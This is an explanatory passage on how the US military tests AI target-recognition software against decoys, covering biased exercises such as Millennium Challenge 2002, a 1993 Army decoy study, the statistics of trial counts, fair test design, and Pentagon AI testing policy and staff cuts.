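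The Army chose Yuma for Project Convergence 2020 partly for its harsh conditions. Temperatures reached 120 degrees Fahrenheit, and aircraft tires blew up on the runway. Coffman told C4ISRNET that if the Army could succeed there, "we can do it almost anywhere on Earth". That is a fair claim about hardware, but for a recognition model, bare ground in bright sun is about as easy as terrain gets. Maven's accuracy dropped when it was used outside the desert.

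### Missing decoys, limited jamming and clean data

A test without decoys can't show how often the system would mistake one for a real target. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (2019) found that US missile defense tests through 2018 had not included the realistic decoys that the system would likely face in an attack. Missile interceptors work nothing like Maven, but their history shows that a test program can run for many years without including the enemy's likely response. Using a few crude decoys can mislead people more than using none, because officials can then truthfully report that the system rejected decoys.

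Jamming is hard to practice at full strength because it also affects people outside the exercise. The Army's plans for its training centers include a closed cellular network, which would let both sides attack phones without disrupting commercial service. Limits on jamming probably also make AI look more resistant to decoys, because crews keep the video links they need to check a suspicious signal.

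No sensor has to recognize simulated units like those at Capstone 6. If the Army counted every target that passed through the network, the total would include many simulated ones.

In Unified Vision, a war game that US Joint Forces Command ran in 2001, the controllers told the opposing commander that the American side had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles. The American commander had never known where they were, according to Zenko (2015) in *Millennium Challenge*. The controllers had assumed that future radars and sensors would find them, which set the sensors' recall at 100% before the game began.

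### Repairs on the range and selective publication

Engineers had spent weeks fitting the system to the range, targets and network at Yuma before reporters arrived. A unit in a new place would start without that advantage, although an army at war may also have engineers nearby, as the overnight retraining for Ukraine showed.

Selective publication can make a lucky result look like evidence that a tool works. Suppose 20 units each try a new targeting tool, and each has a 10% chance of an impressive result even if the tool is no better than the old one. The chance that at least one unit gets such a result is 88%. If only that unit talks to reporters, the public record will contain one success and no failures.

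Joint Forces Command reported to Congress that the Unified Vision game had supported its new ideas about warfare. Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine general who had commanded the opposing force, complained that this was untrue. The command promised him that the next year's exercise would be honest and allow free play.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

That exercise, Millennium Challenge, took place in the summer of 2002, cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members. It is the best-known case of organizers restricting an opposing force that was winning, though it did not test AI recognition.

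Van Riper again commanded the opposing force. As soon as an American carrier group came within range, he attacked it with missiles and explosive speedboats, while his aircraft flew low in radio silence. In the simulation, the attack sank 19 ships, which the controllers then refloated.

In his own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), Van Riper wrote that the controllers had counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship. They had based the number on how many ships the American side needed to continue. A fault in the simulation had helped Van Riper by preventing American missiles from shooting down air-launched ones, but when an expert corrected for this, the losses fell by only one ship.

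Later restrictions kept the opposing force from hiding. Zenko reports that the controllers ordered it to put its air defenses in the open, where the American side could easily destroy them. Van Riper's report reproduces instructions that specified which of his air defense units were "illuminating", meaning their radars were transmitting. A commander who can't control his camouflage or emissions can't test the other side's sensors, even if those sensors find many launchers.

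The organizers had practical reasons to continue the exercise after the fleet was lost. Gen. Buck Kernan, who led Joint Forces Command, had real troops waiting to carry out a landing, and they were available for only 36 hours. He also told Van Riper that a real enemy would not have behaved as Van Riper did. Lt. Gen. B. B. Bell, who commanded the American side, thought everyone had learned from the loss. Thousands of people would have learned much less if the exercise had ended there.

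The restarted exercise is harder to defend as evidence. Myers (2002), an analyst at U.S. Joint Forces Command, wrote in *Millennium Challenge 2002* that the command considered the event successful enough to carry out some of its recommendations immediately. The command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, which the public could not read for years, calls the exercise "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". But in a passage that Zenko quotes, the same report states that the controllers constrained the opposing force until "the end state was scripted".

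### Conditions that make AI look worse

Other conditions at the training centers can make the software look worse than it would against an ordinary enemy. The resident opposing force has hidden its vehicles in the same gullies many times. Lt. Gen. Milford Beagle, who oversaw modernization of the centers, said the opposing force also adapts when visiting units bring something that gives them an advantage. A program that finds 40% of the vehicles hidden by this force might find far more of those hidden by new conscripts on unfamiliar ground. The opposing force's experience is well documented, but nobody has measured how it affects an algorithm's performance.

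Visiting crews are often new to their tools. Maven's users can choose among recognition algorithms, so an inexperienced crew might leave one trained on deserts running while searching a forest. The poor result would reflect the crew's training as well as the software's quality. At Capstone 6, some soldiers didn't know whether their attack drones were connected to the new network.

The rules for scoring kills can bias the result in either direction. At Hohenfels in 2026, a drone could score a kill by hovering over a vehicle for long enough. If the opposing force's drones score easy kills this way, the visiting brigade loses antennas and command posts early, and its targeting software has less data to work with. If the software being tested runs on the drones, the same rule makes it look more effective than it is.

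A low score may soon be out of date because developers can retrain the algorithm. Before an autonomous weapon enters service, Pentagon policy requires a demonstration that its makers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct problems. But the enemy can also change its decoys, so later performance depends on which side adapts faster.

These biases don't necessarily cancel out. In a desert exercise against an expert opposing force, the terrain might cause testers to overstate recall while the opposing force's skill might cause them to understate it, and nobody has measured either effect well enough to estimate the net bias.

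### Decoys in Ukraine

Some of these distortions don't occur in war. No controller refloats a sunk ship or orders a crew to uncover its launcher, and every missile fired at a decoy costs money. At a training center, a simulated shell costs almost nothing, so an opposing force may be more willing than a real army to fire at a doubtful target.

Russia has used real weapons on Ukraine's wooden Patriot launchers, which suggests that free ammunition was not the only reason decoys worked at Fort Polk and Hohenfels. The Ukrainian case doesn't help predict how AI would perform, because people mistook the decoys for real launchers.

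Another Ukrainian deception was meant to fool people rather than recognition software. In December 2024, before an attack near the village of Lyptsi, drones dropped speakers behind Russian lines to play recordings of Ukrainian voices, according to Ryan and Singer. Dozens of armed ground robots then attacked somewhere else, with drones overhead, and the Ukrainians took a section of trench without sending any soldiers across the line. Ryan and Singer don't report how the Russians reacted to the voices, so the surprise of the robot attack may have mattered more than the recordings.

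Combat also produces worse records than a good exercise could. Neither side in Ukraine has a complete list of the other's decoys, and Ryan and Singer found that only a handful of the tens of thousands of public reports on lessons from the war had explored deception.

### A decoy test from 1993

In spring 1993, at Fort Hunter Liggett in California, the Army tested decoys that copied the appearance and heat of the M1 tank and the Bradley. It measured the decoys' effect much more carefully than in any of the recent exercises. *Deception Algorithm* (1994), a study for the Army by the contractor BRTRC, describes the test and which conclusions the data could support.

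The testers began with a controlled trial. They set out an array of decoys and had observers look at it through standard Army sights, by day and by night, from several distances. They collected 50 to 100 valid observations for each combination of sensor, lighting condition and distance.

A platoon of M1 tanks then defended against a larger attacking force in force-on-force battles, some with decoys and some without. Analysts used audio and video tapes to work out what had happened. The defenders were deceiving the attackers, whose crews recognized targets without AI.

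A large fraction of the recorded engagements were against decoys or other false targets, regardless of how well the crews could tell decoys from real vehicles. Recognition was therefore only part of the problem, and crews also had to decide whether to shoot when they were unsure of a target.

BRTRC put both parts into one formula. Leaving out the chance of hitting and destroying the object, it is:

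chance of firing at a decoy = D × (R × F<sub>R</sub> + K × F<sub>K</sub> + U × F<sub>U</sub>)

*D* is the chance of detecting the decoy. *R*, *K* and *U* are the chances that the crew then judges it to be real, a decoy or unknown. Each *F* is the chance that the crew fires after the corresponding judgment.

The actual values are classified, but assumed ones show how the formula works. Suppose a crew detects 80% of decoys. Of those, it judges 50% to be real and fires at 90% of them, judges 20% to be decoys and fires at 10%, and judges 30% to be unknown and fires at 40%. The chance of firing at a decoy is then 47%. If better software halves the share judged real to 25%, and the crew judges the other 25% to be unknown, the chance falls only to 37%. Halving the recognition error reduces wasted fire by about a fifth, because the crew still fires at many unknown objects.

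The study's combat modeling indicated that decoys could improve the defenders' loss exchange ratio, the number of enemy losses for each of their own, by 20% to 50%. Standard Army war games missed this effect because most of them contained only real objects, so simulated crews never wasted time or ammunition on false targets. BRTRC concluded that such models overstate both sides' ability to attack. A modern simulation that sends a network only messages about real units would have the same flaw.

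The testers who collected the 1993 data also did not record whether decoys made attackers change their route or take longer to decide. BRTRC discarded the results for missile shots by infantry fighting vehicles because some combinations of conditions had no samples and none had more than 32.

No detailed results are publicly known from the joint-service tests of camouflage, concealment and deception in the 1990s. Earlier joint tests on other subjects had a poor reputation. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed 13 tests completed between 1972 and 1981 and concluded in *How Well Do The Military Services Perform Jointly In Combat?* that the program provided "few credible answers".

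### How many trials a rate requires

The three decoy engagements at Hohenfels in 2025 don't give a success rate, because nobody has reported how many times observers inspected an inflatable. Even three successes in three inspections would leave the true rate very uncertain. The usual exact 95% interval would run from 29% to 100%, because it excludes rates that would produce three straight successes less than 2.5% of the time, and 0.29³ is about 0.025. For three successes in ten inspections, the interval would run from 7% to 65%.

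The number of trials needed for a given margin of error is approximately:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

Here *m* is the margin and 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95% confidence. A true rate of 50% requires the most trials, about 96 for a margin of ten percentage points and about 384 for a margin of five. Testers would need about 192 trials per condition to measure the difference between two conditions, such as vehicles with and without nets, to within ten points. At a 50% rate, the controlled part of the 1993 test had a margin of about 14 points where it had 50 observations and about ten where it had 100.

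The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a drone passes over eight decoys 12 times each, for 96 looks. A decoy that fools the software once will probably fool it again. If the results for the same decoy have a correlation of 0.5, the 96 looks provide only about as much information as 15 independent looks, and the margin of error grows to roughly 25 points. The three engagements at Hohenfels have the same weakness because the same brigade deceived the same opposing force each time.

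### Designing a fair test

For a fair test, each vehicle and decoy needs a device that records its true position and stores the data until the test is over. If the device transmitted during the test, a receiver might pick up the signal, which would give away the real vehicles if only they carried one. The organizers also have to keep the position data from the people being tested. Millennium Challenge did this well in one respect, by filtering the true positions of American units out of the workstations that Van Riper used to follow his own forces.

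Operators and developers shouldn't know the number of decoys. An operator who knows that exactly half of 40 objects are fake can reject the 20 least convincing ones, which makes the system look better than it is. Some sites should therefore have no decoys and others only decoys. The developers also shouldn't have trained their software on pictures of the sites or the individual vehicles.

The organizers then need separate scores for vehicles in the open, hidden vehicles and decoys. In this example with assumed numbers, two systems face 100 of each.

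| Assumed system | Open vehicles found | Hidden vehicles found | Decoys rejected | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 25 | 75 | 65% |
| B | 75 | 65 | 55 | 65% |

The two systems have the same combined score, but system B finds more than twice as many hidden vehicles, while system A mistakes far fewer decoys for real ones. A commander fighting in woodland with plenty of ammunition would probably choose B. Testers should also count false alarms on empty ground.

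The test should also include people. Testers could show the same scenes to software alone, analysts alone, and analysts using the software, and record what each group would fire at. US doctrine supports measuring decisions. According to Ryan and Singer, it usually treats the enemy's sensors as a way to reach the commander, and a deception plan must lead the commander to a specific decision. If the software reports a decoy as a real target but the officer rejects it, the deception has failed in its purpose.

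Testers can account for retraining by freezing the software for the first round. Engineers could then study its mistakes, update the model and test it again at a new site against new decoys. Organizers would report both scores and the time between rounds, giving commanders a rough idea of how long a new enemy trick might keep working.

A test this controlled removes much of the free play that makes an opposing force valuable. A crew that places decoys according to a statistician's plan can't move them when it notices a weakness. The Army solved this problem in 1993 by running the controlled trial separately from the battles, and it could do so again.

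### Pentagon policy on testing AI

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational tests of AI, which are meant to show how well a system works in realistic use. It requires testers to use an independent data set that shares no examples with the developers' data, and to keep that set from the developers. The set must include unfamiliar conditions and allow for "spurious or erroneous inputs", a phrase that could cover decoys. The measures listed in the manual include precision, recall and robustness against adversarial inputs.

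The manual focuses on models trained on labeled examples, as most recognition models are, and does not yet cover generative AI. It lets testers use synthetic data in the independent set, which could be a weakness because camouflage experiments by Stein and colleagues suggest that image generators reproduce specialized military covers poorly. The generators might have similar trouble with a heated inflatable. The manual applies to systems that the Pentagon is acquiring, so it may not cover an Army experiment with prototypes.

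The Department of Defense's *T&E of AIES Guidebook* (2025), which covers tests during development, recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately because AI models can fail suddenly between the conditions tested. Testers usually measure a system at selected points, such as certain ranges and light levels, and assume that performance changes smoothly between them. For the worst case, the guidebook recommends red teams, which search for failures and use each result to choose the next test.

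Average results against decoys can overstate how well software would perform against an enemy who adapts. Suppose testers build ten decoys of each of ten designs, and the software classifies every decoy of one design as a real target and rejects all the others. The software accepts 10% of the decoys overall. An enemy who discovered the successful design would build only that one, and the software would accept all of them.

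The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists adversarial testing among its methods. Automated tools can search for a system's weaknesses, but according to the guidebook they all assume that testers have an approved simulation. For decoys, that simulation would have to reproduce how wood, fabric and heaters look to each sensor. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, notes that technical measures may not match operational performance, so even a system that does well in all these tests may perform worse than expected in the field.

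### Fewer people to oversee the tests

The manual on operational testing came from the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the military services' own tests. On May 27, 2025, less than six months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office reduced to 30 civilians and 15 service members. It had 94 staff (82 civilians and 12 service members), a defense official told DefenseScoop, so the order cut its staff by 52%. An August letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites a USNI News report that the Pentagon would also cut the office's budget by 80%.

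Hegseth argued that the Pentagon's testing-oversight office did redundant work and slowed the delivery of weapons. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former officials said the staff cut could speed up fielding but risked losing independent oversight. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said the quality of the office's second opinions might suffer, though safety might not.

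A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The office had 173 weapon programs on its list in 2025, which at its new size is nearly four per employee, including administrators, up from fewer than two. Staff told GAO that they had more programs than before, programs outside their expertise, or both, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. A halted support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. GAO did not specifically assess tests of recognition software, but enforcing the manual's requirements for independent data and unfamiliar conditions takes people with time and expertise.

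Training may become more realistic even if testing does not. Besides the altered Bradleys, the Army plans to add more jamming, a device that imitates enemy radar signals, and mock enemy drones that can fly in swarms to its training centers. It scheduled the larger drones to start arriving in fiscal 2028. New instruments should also record simulated fire more accurately.

Singer and Graham, who reported the Zhurihe battle in Defense One, want the US military to put real and fake targets in every major exercise. They also call for rigorous testing instead of "one-off demos". The two proposals would work best together, because even an exercise with hundreds of decoys can't produce a usable rate unless someone records how often the brigade in training looks at them.
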